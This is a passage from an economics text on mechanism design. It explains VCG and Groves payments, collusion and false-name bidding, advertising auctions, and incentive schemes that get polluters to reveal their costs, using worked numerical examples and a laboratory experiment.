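Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a head office that divides a scarce resource among divisions. Only each division's manager knows how productive the division is, and managers who keep their own division's profit have a reason to mislead the head office. Groves let each manager keep that profit and added a payment equal to the other divisions' expected profit, which the head office calculates from all the managers' reports, minus a fixed amount. A manager's income then rises and falls with the profit of the whole company, and the head office needs no information beyond the reports.

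In the notation used earlier, $u_i(x, \theta_i)$ is what decision $x$ is worth to a person of type $\theta_i$. The operator collects reports $r$ and chooses the decision $x^*(r)$ that maximises the reported total $\sum_j u_j(x, r_j)$. Under a Groves rule, person $i$ pays

$$P_i = h_i(r_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} u_j\big(x^*(r), r_j\big),$$

where $h_i$ can be any function of the other people's reports. Clarke's charge, which most people now mean by "the VCG payment", sets

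$$h_i(r_{-i}) = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(x, r_j).$$

This is the highest total the others could have reached without person $i$, so the payment equals what they lose because person $i$ is present.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, give a short proof that honesty is best. After paying, person $i$ has

$$u_i\big(x^*(r), \theta_i\big) + \sum_{j \ne i} u_j\big(x^*(r), r_j\big) - h_i(r_{-i}).$$

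Person $i$ cannot affect the last term. The other two terms add up to the total value of the decision, taking the others' reports at face value. Person $i$'s report affects this total only through the decision. If person $i$ reports honestly, the operator chooses the decision that maximises this total, so a lie cannot leave person $i$ better off. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

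### What Ann and Ben pay

On the original day at the machine, the jobs were worth 18 to Ann, 14 to Ben, 10 to Cara and 6 to Dan, and each user cost every other user 4 in delay. Ann and Ben should use the machine, for a net total of 18 + 14 − 8 = 24. If Ann were absent, the best group would be Ben and Cara, with a net total of 14 + 10 − 8 = 16. With Ann there, Ben gets 14 − 4 = 10 and Cara gets nothing. Ann's presence reduces the others' total from 16 to 10, a loss of 6.

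| | Others' best total without this person | Others' total with this person | Payment | Left after delay and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Ben | 20 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Cara | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The Pigouvian charge was 4, the delay that Ann and Ben cause each other. Ann's VCG payment is 6 because it allows for what the others would do without her. Ben would share the machine with Cara and suffer the same delay of 4, so Ann's presence makes him no worse off. Cara loses the 10 − 4 = 6 that she would have gained.

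When the operator charged nothing, Cara could get in by reporting 17. The same lie still makes the operator choose Ann and Cara, but Cara now pays 10, because the others' total falls from 24 to 14. She is left with 10 − 4 − 10 = −4. The true total also falls by 4, from 24 to 20, so she bears the whole loss from her lie.

The payments also adjust to the two mornings that no posted charge could handle. When the jobs are worth 18, 16, 15 and 6, the operator admits the first two people and each pays 11, which is what the third would have gained in a group of two. When the jobs are worth 18, 9, 2 and 1, the first two each pay 4 for the delay they cause each other, since nobody else is worth admitting in their place.

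### A total bill and a price per unit

Unlike a Pigouvian charge, a VCG payment is a single amount for the whole effect of a user's presence on others, and the operator can calculate it only from users' reports. The difference between the two depends on how large each user is.

In the smoke example, the marginal benefit of smoke was $12 - x$ and the damage was $x^2/2$. Suppose the operator knows the damage and several identical workshops share the benefit equally. Regardless of the number of workshops, the efficient total is 6 units, and at a charge of 6 per unit they would pay 36 in total.

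| Number of workshops | Total VCG payments | Total Pigouvian charges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 36 |
| 2 | 30 | 36 |
| 10 | 35.1 | 36 |
| 100 | 35.9 | 36 |

A single factory's VCG payment is the total damage of 18, as under Kaplow and Shavell's schedule. With a hundred workshops, each pays about 6 per unit, as under Collinge and Oates's permits, because the others hardly change what they do when one workshop leaves.

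Groves noticed this connection too. The payments in the company he models amount to prices for the resource, but each division has its own rule for calculating its price. If there are a great many tiny divisions, they all face the same rule. With many small users, VCG payments still have the advantage that the operator doesn't have to guess total demand in advance, while a posted charge lets users know the price before they act and doesn't require them to report anything.

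### No other payments will do

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that when people's preferences can take any form, every rule that always picks the efficient decision and makes honesty a dominant strategy is a Groves rule. An operator who dislikes something about these payments therefore can't find others outside the Groves family that have both properties.

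Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the result still holds when the operator can rule out many preferences in advance. It is enough that any possible set of values can change smoothly into any other, passing only through possible sets. This condition is met, for example, whenever every weighted average of two possible sets of values is also possible.

To see why, take any other rule and write each payment as a Groves payment plus an extra term that might depend on the person's own report. An honest report already makes the total as large as possible, so a tiny lie loses almost nothing, just as a small step from a hilltop loses almost no height. If the extra term rose or fell steadily as the report changed, a tiny lie in one direction would therefore leave the person better off. For honesty to be the best choice, the extra term must be the same whatever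 the person reports, which makes the payment a Groves payment.

This argument fails when there are gaps between the possible values. Suppose Ben values an object at 3 and Ann's value can only be 0 or 10. Every Groves rule makes Ann pay 3 more when she wins than when she loses, but a difference of 7 would also keep her honest. If her value could also be 5, a difference of 7 would lead her to report 0 when it was 5, and Ben would get an object worth more to her than to him.

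Values in most applications have no such gaps, so an operator who insists on efficiency and dominant strategies has to accept the faults of Groves rules. Their payments cannot in general be made to sum to zero, and other problems arise when people act together or the operator isn't trustworthy.

### Rings and false names

The proof assumes that everyone acts alone. Ann and Ben each pay 6 only because Cara reports 10. If Cara reported 8, they would each pay 4. Cara gets nothing if she reports honestly, so Ann and Ben could give her 1 each to report 8. All three would gain at the operator's expense, though the right people would still use the machine.

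In a second-price auction for one object, a ring of colluding bidders gains only if it includes the two people who value the object most. But such a ring is easy to hold together, because the agreed winner bids their full value and a member who breaks the agreement can win only by paying more than the object is worth to them. When winners pay their own bids, the agreed winner has to bid low to profit, and another member can cheat by bidding slightly more. *Bidder collusion* (2006) describes collusion as probably the most serious practical threat to revenue and finds that designers of new auctions seem to give it little attention.

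Collusion can also change who wins. Suppose there are two machines. Ann's job needs both and is worth 10, while Ben and Cara each need one for a job worth 3. If everyone reports truthfully, Ann gets both machines and pays 6. But if Ben and Cara both report 10, they get a machine each and pay nothing. Ben pays nothing because the others' best total without him is 10, and with him it is still 10, all from Cara. The same holds for Cara. The true total value falls from 10 to 6. One person with two jobs worth 3 each could do the same by signing up under two names.

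Large buyers also gain by merging, as Vickrey pointed out. In an example from MacKie-Mason and Varian, three units of a good are for sale. One buyer values successive units at 10, 8 and 6, and another values them at 9, 7 and 5. The first buyer gets two units and pays 7 + 5 = 12, and the second gets one and pays 6. If the two merged, no other buyer would lose anything, so they would get all three units for free.

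Clarke replied that in large groups the surplus is so small that nobody would bother with a side deal. This is persuasive for street lighting, but less so for an auction with five bidders. Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, notes that when winners pay their own bids, a group gains nothing by hiding that it is one, although such auctions don't guarantee efficiency. He also describes payments that resist collusion, but the operator must know how types are distributed to calculate them.

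### Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium

Honesty is a dominant strategy, but people might settle on a different equilibrium. In Csóka's example, two people bid in a second-price auction for an object worth 0 or 2 to the first and 1 or 3 to the second. The first always bids 0 and the second always bids 3, so the second always wins and pays nothing. The first could win only by bidding more than 3, and would then pay 3 for something worth at most 2. Neither gains by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. But when the object is worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second, it goes to the person who values it less.

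Such an equilibrium depends on people using strategies that never do better than honesty and sometimes do worse. If there were any chance that the second bidder would bid their true value of 1, the first would do better to bid 2 than 0. Csóka therefore considers it an advantage of VCG payments that the efficient outcome remains when people discard such strategies one after another. The equilibrium is more worrying when the same bidders meet often, because one of them can build a reputation for always bidding high.

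### Hard sums and secret numbers

The operator has to find the best allocation exactly, and then find it again with each user removed in turn. On the shared machine this is easy, because everyone causes the same delay and the best group is always the people with the highest values. If the delays differed from pair to pair, the operator might have to compare every possible group, and 30 people can form more than a billion. A good approximation isn't enough, because the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy depends on the operator choosing the best allocation for the reported values. One solution is to draw up a shorter list of allocations in advance and find the exact best one on it. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, but the best allocation overall might not be on the list.

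The operator might also misuse what users report about the value of their use. It could invent a fifth user with a job worth 13, and Ann and Ben would still get the machine but would pay 9 each instead of 6. Vickrey foresaw this and wanted a trustworthy person to hold the sealed bids and deliver them all at once. He also worried that a corrupt agent and the top bidder might pay the runner-up to keep quiet, so that the third-highest bid set the price. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) cites an estimate that nearly 10 per cent of bidders on eBay Motors bid on a seller's behalf to push up the price. It argues that much of auction theory leaves such cheating to outside enforcement.

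An ascending auction solves part of the problem, since the winner never discloses how much more they would have paid.

### Stamps and advertisements

*Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) follows second-price auctions from nineteenth-century stamp sales to online commerce. The largest modern use of second-price auctions is in advertising. Search engines sell several places on a results page at once, usually through the generalised second-price auction, which charges each advertiser the next-highest bid per click. When more than one place is for sale, this charge is not a VCG payment.

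Suppose the top place brings 100 clicks and the lower one 80, and a click is worth 10 to Ann, 8 to Ben and 5 to Cara. If all three bid honestly, Ann pays 8 a click for the top place and keeps 200. By bidding 6, she would get the lower place at 5 a click and keep 400. Under VCG payments, she would pay 560 for the top place, made up of 160 for the 20 clicks that Ben loses and 400 for the 80 that Cara loses. She would keep 440 there and 400 in the lower place, so she has no reason to bid less than 10.

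Facebook (now Meta) adopted VCG payments for its advertisements. Google kept the generalised second price for search and used VCG payments for some advertisements on other websites. In 2019 Google moved its main display-advertising exchange to auctions in which winners pay their own bids, and in 2021 it did the same for most of its AdSense service. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search and found that it had adjusted its search-advertising auction to raise prices. In 2025 the judge ordered the company to disclose material changes to its ad auctions. An advertiser has little reason to bid honestly in a second-price auction if the seller can use the bid to set the price.

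Many advertisers now set a target, such as at least a dollar of sales for every dollar spent, and let software choose their bids. The proof that truthful bidding is optimal under VCG assumes that bidders maximise value minus payment, which this software doesn't do. Suppose an advertiser has won something worth 10 for a price of 4. The software can then pay 8 for something worth 5 and still meet the target, because it has bought 15 of value for 12. It therefore bids more than the item is worth to the advertiser, and may win it from a rival who values it at 8.

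### Bidders who care who else wins

So far, users have affected one another only through delay, and everyone knew its size. But a company that loses an auction may care which of its rivals wins. Suppose a patent is worth 10 to Ann's company, 8 to Ben's and nothing to Cara's, but Cara's company would lose 5 in sales if Ann's got it. A second-price auction would sell the patent to Ann's company for 8. The companies' total value would then be 10 − 5 = 5, but it would be 8 if Ben's company got the patent.

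VCG payments handle this if Cara's company reports its loss along with its value. The operator then sells to Ben's company, which pays 5, the other two companies' net gain if Ann's company had won. Cara's company pays 2 although it buys nothing, because its report reduced the other companies' total from 10 to 8. It would still rather pay 2 than lose 5. The general version in MacKie-Mason and Varian covers any pattern of such effects, if people measure them in money and report them.

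Getting everyone to take part is harder, because a company that stays away still suffers if the wrong rival wins. Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti studied this problem in 1996. In their model, the seller threatens each buyer by announcing in advance who will get the object if that buyer refuses to take part. According to *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite, 2023), each buyer in the model knows how much harm it would do to others but not how much they would do to it. In the patent example, Ann's company would know what Cara's would lose, but Cara's would not. Cara's company could therefore not report its loss, and values would no longer be private.

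### When one person knows what another's use is worth

Suppose Ann has surveyed an oilfield and found that its size is $s$. The field is worth $2 + 2s$ to her and $5 + s/2$ to Ben, who has no survey. If $s$ is 4, it is worth 10 to Ann and 7 to Ben. Ann's VCG payment would be Ben's value, which the operator has to calculate from her report. If she reports 2.5 instead of 4, the operator calculates values of 7 for her and 6.25 for Ben, so she still wins but pays 6.25 instead of 7. The proof that truthful reporting is optimal fails here because Ann's report changes what she pays even when it doesn't change the decision.

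The operator can repair the rule by charging Ann what Ben's value would be at the smallest field size for which she should still win. That size is 2, so she pays 6 for any larger size she reports. Ann then gains from winning exactly when the field is larger than 2, so she has no reason to lie. This kind of repair works if one number sums up what each person knows and affects that person's own value more than anyone else's.

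Without the last condition, no payments work. Suppose a field of size $s$ is worth $4 + s$ to Ann and $2 + 2s$ to Ben. A field of size 1 should go to Ann, since it is worth 5 to her and 4 to Ben. A field of size 4 should go to Ben, since it is worth 10 to him and 8 to Ann. Let $d$ be the extra amount that Ann pays if she gets the field. For her to report the size honestly, $d$ must be at most 5 when the field is small and at least 8 when it is large, but $d$ cannot depend on the size she reports except through who gets the field.

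People usually have more than one piece of private information. Ann might know both the size of the field and her own drilling costs. The field could be worth 8 to her either because it is large but expensive for her to drill, or because it is small but cheap to drill. If it is worth 10 to Ben when large and only 5 when small, Ben should get it in the first case and Ann in the second. But Ann cares only about her own 8 and what she pays, so she has no reason to behave differently in the two cases. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved in 2001 that when people have several independent pieces of information, no payments achieve efficiency except in special cases.

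### Paying in two stages

Claudio Mezzetti proposed a way round this in 2004. The operator makes the decision first and settles the payments only after everyone has seen what it was worth to them. If Ben gets the large oilfield, he reports that it turned out to be worth 10, and the operator pays Ann 10. Ann values the field at 8, so she does better by reporting honestly that it is large. But Ben's report affects only Ann's payment, so he gains nothing from either lying or being accurate, and Ann might offer him a share for an inflated figure. The payments also have to wait until the oil has been extracted.

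Daddario and colleagues pay for the information beforehand instead. In their main example, a government assigns radio frequencies to telecommunications companies, whose values depend on whether a new regulation passes. Each company has a private hint about this, perhaps from its lobbying. The companies first report their hints, and the government rewards each one according to how its hint compares with the others'. The government then publishes the resulting odds. After that, each company's value depends only on things the company itself knows, so ordinary VCG payments work. The companies also report how much interference they would suffer from one another.

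The rewards work because the hints are related. Suppose the regulation is as likely to pass as not, and each hint is right 80 per cent of the time. A company that reports its hint honestly matches another honest company's hint with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a company that lies matches it with probability 0.32. A reward of 10 for a match gives an honest company 3.6 more on average than a lying one, which is enough if a false hint could gain the company at most 3 in the assignment that follows. In a large market, a single hint barely changes the odds, so small rewards are enough. Daddario and colleagues prove that any deficit disappears as the numbers of companies and frequencies grow.

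Reporting hints honestly is not a dominant strategy, and companies that all agreed to report the same hint would collect every reward. The rewards also fail if the hints are unrelated, as in Jehiel and Moldovanu's result.

Sometimes people know each other's values directly, as colleagues or neighbours do. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) examines when an operator can then give a prize to the person who values it most without payments. In the model, everyone benefits somewhat when the winner values the prize highly, and everyone knows the values of the people they are connected to. An operator can guarantee the right winner, whatever people believe about each other, only if at least two people are connected to everybody else. Each of the two can check the other's report, and the operator withholds part of the prize if they disagree. If the operator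 instead wants the largest total benefit, and some people benefit more from one winner than from another, the guarantee requires that everyone know everyone else's value.

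## Getting polluters to reveal their costs

A pollution regulator can often estimate the harm smoke does to crops and lungs, but only the firms know what it would cost them to emit less. The efficient charge depends on both. If the regulator asks firms for their costs, their answers will depend on how they expect it to use the information.

Before the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, the Environmental Protection Agency surveyed polluters about their costs. According to *Tell the Truth or Not?* (Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2019), the firms overstated or overestimated these costs, so forecasts of the permit price were far too high and the government allowed much more pollution than the true costs justified.

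### Why firms misreport

Suppose a factory emits 18 units when unregulated. Cutting back to $L$ units costs it $5(18-L)^2$, and $L$ units do damage of $5L^2$. The next unit is therefore worth $10(18-L)$ to the factory and does harm of $10L$. The two are equal at 9 units, where both are 90. The regulator knows everything except the number 18, so it asks the factory for it. It then issues permits for half the reported number, the level at which the reported benefit of another unit equals the harm.

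If the permits are free, the factory wants 18 of them to avoid cleaning up at all, so it reports 36. The damage is then 1,620. At 9 units, the damage and the cleaning cost together would have been 810.

If the factory must buy its permits at the Pigouvian price of $10L$ each, it makes the opposite mistake on purpose. Its bill is $10L^2$, so it wants the $L$ that minimises

$$5(18-L)^2 + 10L^2 ,$$

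which is 6, and it reports 12. The price drops from 90 to 60. The factory spends 720 on cleaning and 360 on permits, a total of 1,080, while an honest report would have cost it 405 + 810 = 1,215. Understating pays because each permit the factory gives up makes all its other permits cheaper. A tiny firm in a large market couldn't do this, because its purchases hardly move the price.

### Permits that the government buys back

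In 1977 Evan Kwerel published a scheme that sets these two temptations against each other. The regulator adds up the firms' reports and issues permits as before. It also promises firms a subsidy equal to the marginal damage at the number of permits issued, for each unused permit they hold. The firms buy their permits in a competitive market.

Suppose many tiny firms together have the same demand for permits as the factory. The table shows what happens when their combined reports understate, match or overstate that demand.

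| Reported total | Permits issued | Subsidy | Market price | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 60 | 120 | 6 |
| 18 | 9 | 90 | **90** | 9 |
| 24 | 12 | 120 | 120 | 6 |

If firms understate their costs, permits are scarce and the sixth sells for its true value of 120. If they overstate them, the regulator issues 12 permits, but the government buys permits back at 120, so nobody will sell one for less. Firms then use only 6 and sell the other 6 back. Either lie raises the price, which hurts firms that have to buy their permits. Each firm therefore does best by reporting honestly if it expects the others to do the same.

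The argument depends on the firms paying for their permits. Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, proved that if the regulator gives the permits away, the only equilibrium is for firms to push the subsidy as high as it can go. In the example, firms that report honestly and receive 9 free permits bear a cleaning cost of 405. If they report 36 instead, they get 18 permits and a subsidy of 180. They then cut their emissions to zero at a cost of 1,620 and sell the permits back for 3,240.

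The general proof looks at one firm that receives a fraction $\omega_i$ of the $l$ permits and emits $X_i$. Once the total is overstated, the subsidy $s$ sets the market price, and a small increase in $s$ changes the firm's costs by

$$X_i - \omega_i l - \frac{\omega_i s}{D''(l)}$$

per unit of increase. The first two terms are the permits the firm uses minus the permits it holds. The last is the value of the extra permits it receives, because a higher subsidy goes with a larger issue. Since the industry as a whole uses fewer permits than it holds, some firms must gain from a higher subsidy, and they go on exaggerating until they reach whatever ceiling the regulator has set. Firms that would lose can't stop them, because the least a firm can report is a demand of zero.

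Selling the permits in an auction where everyone pays the same price doesn't reliably fix the scheme. Montero points out that bidders in such auctions, even when there are many of them, can settle on prices far below the competitive one, because each bids for fewer units than it wants so that the units it does buy are cheaper. Firms that expect a cheap auction will exaggerate in their reports, buy many permits and sell them back. *Citizens' demand for permits and Kwerel's incentive compatible mechanism for pollution control* adds that the scheme also stops being truthful when members of the public buy permits to keep the air clean. Replacing the buy-back with a minimum price solves this second problem but not the first, because firms that expect the auction to end at the minimum price would understate their demand to lower that minimum.

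### A tax schedule for each firm

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, raised other objections to Kwerel's scheme. It needs a competitive permit market, which an industry with few firms won't have. It is hard to use when one firm's smoke does more harm than another's, because firms would then face different prices and a black market could develop. A firm also does best by reporting honestly only if it expects the other firms to report honestly.

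They replaced it with an adaptation of VCG payments. The regulator collects reports and calculates the efficient emissions $x^*$ from them. Firm $i$ then faces a tax on its actual emissions $x_i$ of

$$T_i(x_i) = D\big(x_i, x^*_{-i}\big) + \sum_{j \ne i} C_j\big(x^*_j\big) - A_i ,$$

where $D$ is the damage, $C_j$ is another firm's reported cleaning cost, and $A_i$ depends only on the other firms' reports. With its own cleaning cost added, the firm bears the whole social cost apart from a fixed amount, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The bill follows the damage itself and not its slope, so the scheme works even where marginal damage falls, as it did when the laundry closed.

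The scheme doesn't balance the government's budget, and each firm faces its own nonlinear schedule. As with other VCG payments, honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. In an example from Montero, total pollution is fixed, and every firm claims that cutting its pollution to an equal share of the total would cost it nothing. No firm then pays anything, and the permits don't go to the firms that need them most.

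Dasgupta and colleagues also showed that if firms can't send reports, the regulator can tax each one on the average damage and the average costs of the others, calculated from publicly known probabilities. This works only if knowing one firm's costs doesn't help predict another's. Some loss remains because a firm can't adjust to the others' actual costs, but it becomes a negligible fraction of the benefit when there are many similar firms. Weitzman compared the two simplest schedules of this kind, a fixed charge and a fixed quantity.

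### Montero's auction

Montero wanted to create the same incentives with an instrument that regulators already use. The firm submits a demand curve showing how many permits it would buy at each price. The regulator issues the number of permits $L$ at which this curve meets the marginal damage $D'(L)$, and charges the price at that point for each permit. It then returns a fraction $\alpha$ of the payment.

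The examples above show what goes wrong at the extremes. If the regulator returns everything, the permits are free and the firm exaggerates, and if it returns nothing, the firm understates. To find the right fraction, compare what the firm minimises with what the regulator would like to minimise:

$$C(L) + (1-\alpha)\,L\,D'(L) \qquad\text{and}\qquad C(L) + D(L).$$

They are the same if $(1-\alpha)\,L\,D'(L) = D(L)$, so the refund must be

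$$\alpha(L) = 1 - \frac{D(L)}{L\,D'(L)} .$$

The firm then pays exactly the damage. If damage is proportional to pollution, $\alpha$ is zero and the auction amounts to an ordinary Pigouvian charge. The firm gets back half its payment if damage grows with the square of pollution, as in the example, and two-thirds if it grows with the cube.

The factory that emits 18 units therefore gets 9 permits at 90 each, pays 810 and receives 405 back. The table compares this payment rule with the other two, assuming the factory reports whatever suits it best.

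| | Free permits | Full price | Half refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported maximum | 36 | 12 | 18 |
| Permits | 18 | 6 | 9 |
| Net payment | 0 | 360 | 405 |
| Cleaning cost | 0 | 720 | 405 |
| Damage | 1,620 | 180 | 405 |
| Cleaning cost plus damage | 1,620 | 900 | **810** |

A single firm pays the same bill as under Kaplow and Shavell's schedule, but here the regulator knows the total before the firm emits anything. The firm doesn't need to know the damage curve either, as long as it believes that the regulator will apply the rule. A firm that knows little about the damage has more reason to reveal its whole demand curve, since it can't tell which part will matter.

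The refund costs the government money it could have used to cut other taxes. Montero shows that if this makes a pound of revenue worth more than a pound, the regulator should shrink the refund and accept that the firm will understate a little and pollute less than the efficient amount. Spulber (1988), in *Optimal Environmental Regulation Under Asymmetric Information*, reached a related result for an industry that also sells a product. The regulator can achieve the efficient outcome only if the gains from trade, net of the damage, exceed the extra profits that firms earn from their private information.

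### Several firms and the residual damage curve

With more than one firm, the regulator draws up a separate curve for each from the other firms' bids. Suppose there are two factories, which would emit 22 and 26 units if left alone, and the costs and damage have the same form as before. At a price of $p$, the larger factory bids for $26 - p/10$ permits. The regulator is willing to issue $p/10$ in total, because that is where marginal damage equals $p$. The number left for the smaller factory is

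$$\frac{p}{10} - \Big(26 - \frac{p}{10}\Big) = \frac{p}{5} - 26 .$$

Equivalently, the smaller factory can have $x$ permits at a price of $130 + 5x$, which Montero calls the residual marginal damage. It starts at 130 because that would be the price if the larger factory were alone.

The smaller factory's own demand meets this curve at 6 permits and a price of 160. It pays 960 and gets 90 back, so its net payment is 870, the area under the curve. This equals the cost it imposes on everyone else. Without it, the larger factory would emit 13 units instead of 10, and the damage and the larger factory's cleaning costs would each be 435 lower. The larger factory gets 10 permits at the same price, paying 1,600 and getting 250 back. Since a factory's own bid doesn't affect the curve it faces, bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy.

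Refunds shrink quickly as the number of firms grows, because VCG payments approach Pigouvian charges when each user is small. Montero calculates that if $n$ identical firms share an industry's demand, and the marginal benefit falls as steeply as the marginal damage rises, each firm gets back a fraction $1/(4n-2)$ of its payment. This is half for one firm, 10 per cent for three and 2.6 per cent for ten.

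If the two factories colluded, with one bidding for both and the other staying away, they would pay 1,280 between them instead of 2,220. They would still want 16 permits, because a single bidder would bear the whole damage. Montero proves that the most profitable agreement always takes this form, so collusion reduces the government's revenue without changing how much firms pollute. Under the tax schedules of Dasgupta and colleagues, colluding firms would overstate their costs together, since one firm's exaggeration raises the deduction $A_i$ on another's bill. Montero's result requires that cartel members can pass permits and money to one another. If they couldn't, they might each bid a little less instead, and pollution would fall below the efficient level.

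### A test in the laboratory

Requate and colleagues tested the auction on 623 students at the Science University of Malaysia. Each student ran a factory that would emit 18, 22 or 26 units if left alone, and reported this number to a regulator played by the computer. The costs and damage were those in the examples above. Some students got their permits free, some paid the full Pigouvian price and some got Montero's refund, in industries of one, two or three factories. After three practice rounds they played 20 more, and the computer picked four of these 20 at random to set their pay. An on-screen calculator showed students what they would earn from any combination of reports.

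In the last ten rounds, students who ran a single factory with a true maximum of 18 reported an average of 34.7 when permits were free, 12.8 at full price and 17.8 with the refund. The most profitable reports were 36, 12 and 18. With free permits and three factories, students reported between three and four times their true emissions.

To measure efficiency, Requate and colleagues divided the lowest possible sum of cleaning costs and damage by the sum that the students' reports produced.

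| Factories | Free permits | Full price | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50–54% | 90–91% | 99–100% |
| 2 | 32–39% | 97–98% | 92–99% |
| 3 | 30–31% | 99% | 98–99% |

The refund made a clear difference only when there was a single factory. With two or three, plain sale at the Pigouvian price did as well, which surprised Requate and colleagues. Their equilibrium calculations largely explain this. A lone factory that gives up a permit lowers the price by 10. If it has one rival, the rival takes up half of that permit and the price falls by only 5, so the factory gains less from understating. In the industry with maximums of 22 and 26, self-interested reports at full price lead to 13.7 permits instead of 16, which raises the total cost by only about 1 per cent.

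Students in the same industry could have earned more by jointly reporting much lower numbers, under either the full price or the refund, but they didn't manage to. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of collusion, though managers who know each other and meet every quarter have more opportunity to collude than students at separate screens.

The test was also easy, because a student had to report only one number, the regulator knew the rest of the cost curve, and the calculator did the arithmetic. Firms that had to submit whole curves might do worse under any of the payment rules, and nobody knows whether plain sale would still work as well as the refund. The refund is most useful where there are very few polluters. Requate and colleagues mention Lake Dillon in Colorado, where four municipal waste-water plants hold tradable rights, and a Canadian limit on emissions from six power stations,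 all owned by one company.

### The auctions that governments run

No government has used a VCG-style permit auction on a large scale. Khezr and MacKenzie, in *An efficient and implementable auction for environmental rights*, attribute this to the complicated payment rules. The European Union, California and the north-eastern American states all charge every winner the same price per permit and refund nothing. Montero's refund would also require the auctioneer to know the damage curve, while in practice politicians fix the total number of permits.

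Khezr and MacKenzie therefore propose a simpler rule for a fixed total. Each firm names one price for all the permits it needs, and the regulator must already know how many that is. The highest bidders win and pay the highest losing bid. If the last winner could get only part of what it needs, it gets nothing and the regulator withholds those permits, even though firms want them. A firm can't win fewer permits at a lower price by bidding less than the permits are worth to it, so it bids honestly.

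The existing auctions are open to the understatement described above, and in Europe the ten largest firms hold about 30 per cent of the permits. Goldner, Immorlica and Lucier (2019), in *Reducing Inefficiency in Carbon Auctions with Imperfect Competition*, show that the harm can be severe. When large firms hold back their bids, permits go to firms that value them less, and the pollution can then do more damage than the permits are worth. They recommend a price floor at least as high as the average damage per permit when all the permits are sold. If the regulator offers 16 permits and damage is $5L^2$, the floor is 1,280/16 = 80. Firms then buy only permits they value at 80 or more, so the sale as a whole can't do net harm. The floor also guarantees a fixed fraction of the value the auction could have had with honest bidders, unless a single firm accounts for most of that value.

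### Firms that know each other's costs

Montero assumes that firms know nothing about one another. If they know a great deal, the regulator can let them set each other's prices. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) describes a two-stage scheme for this. In the first stage, the factory and the laundry each name a price per unit of smoke. In the second, the factory decides how much to emit. The factory pays the price that the laundry named, and the laundry receives the price that the factory named. The factory also pays a penalty if the two prices differ.

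The penalty leads the factory to name the same price as the laundry. Suppose both name 8, and the factory's marginal benefit is $12 - x$ and the marginal damage $x$, as in the earlier smoke example. The factory emits 4 units. The laundry receives 8 per unit, but the last unit harms it by only 4, so it would like more smoke and names a lower price. If both name 5, the factory emits 7 units, the last of which does 7 of harm, so the laundry names a higher price. The two are content to keep their prices only when both name 6, the Pigouvian charge. The regulator doesn't need to know the damage or the costs.

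Duggan and Roberts, in *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution* (2002), apply a similar idea to polluters. Each firm buys permits and states how many its neighbour will buy, and it pays a penalty if that number is wrong. A firm's permit price is the marginal damage calculated from its neighbour's statement about it and the other firms' purchases. In the example with two factories, the larger one states that the smaller will buy 6 permits and buys 10 itself, so the smaller one pays 160 per permit and does buy 6. It gains nothing by buying less, because its own purchase doesn't affect its price. Duggan and Roberts prove that the efficient outcome is the only equilibrium, which neither Kwerel nor Dasgupta and colleagues could guarantee. With at least three firms, they can also make the payments balance.

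This works only if the larger factory can predict what the smaller one will buy, which requires knowing its costs. If it wrongly expected 7 and still bought 10 itself, the smaller factory would face a price of 170 and buy only 5. Small errors like this do limited harm. But cleaning costs are often trade secrets, and a competitor's engineers may know no more than the regulator. In that case, firms cannot work out the numbers they are supposed to state, so there is no reason to expect them to reach the equilibrium. Montero's auction avoids this problem because each firm needs to know only its own costs. The regulator must still know the damage, as in Duggan and Roberts's scheme but not Varian's.

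## Charging the expected externality, and balancing the budget

On the original day at the shared machine, Ann and Ben each pay 6 under VCG payments. The operator therefore collects 12, which is half of the net total of 24 that their use of the machine produces. A landlord would be happy to keep this money, but if the four users own the machine together, they will want it back.

Suppose the operator returns the money in equal shares of 3. Cara doesn't use the machine, but she now gains by lying. If she reports 13 instead of 10, Ann and Ben still get the machine but pay 9 each, and Cara's share rises from 3 to 4.5. A refund weakens the incentive to report truthfully whenever a person's own report affects its size.

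### Why VCG payments don't sum to zero

The operator still has some freedom, because the term $h_i$ in a Groves payment can depend in any way on the other people's reports. Some choice of it might make all the payments cancel. If $W(r)$ is the total reported value of the chosen decision among $n$ people, the payments add up to

$$\sum_i P_i = \sum_i h_i(r_{-i}) - (n-1)\,W(r),$$

because each person's value comes off the payments of the $n-1$ others. A balanced budget therefore requires the $h_i$ to add up to $(n-1)W(r)$. Each $h_i$ leaves out one person's report, so $W$ must be a sum of pieces that each leave out somebody.

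Clarke's street lighting example, where the extra charges left a surplus of 2, meets this condition. The starting values were 10 for Ann, 8 for Ben and 6 for Cara. The operator can pay each person one-twelfth of the squared difference between the other two people's starting values. Ann and Cara then get 4/12 each and Ben gets 16/12, for a total of 2. The refunds match the surplus for any three starting values at which each pair would still buy some lighting, and nobody can change their own refund. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, credit Groves and Martin Loeb with noticing that quadratic values of this kind are an exception.

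An example from Csóka shows the usual case. Ann, Ben and Cara must decide whether to go ahead with a joint project. Each of them independently values it at −6 or 10, with equal probability. Going ahead is efficient if at least two of them value it at 10.

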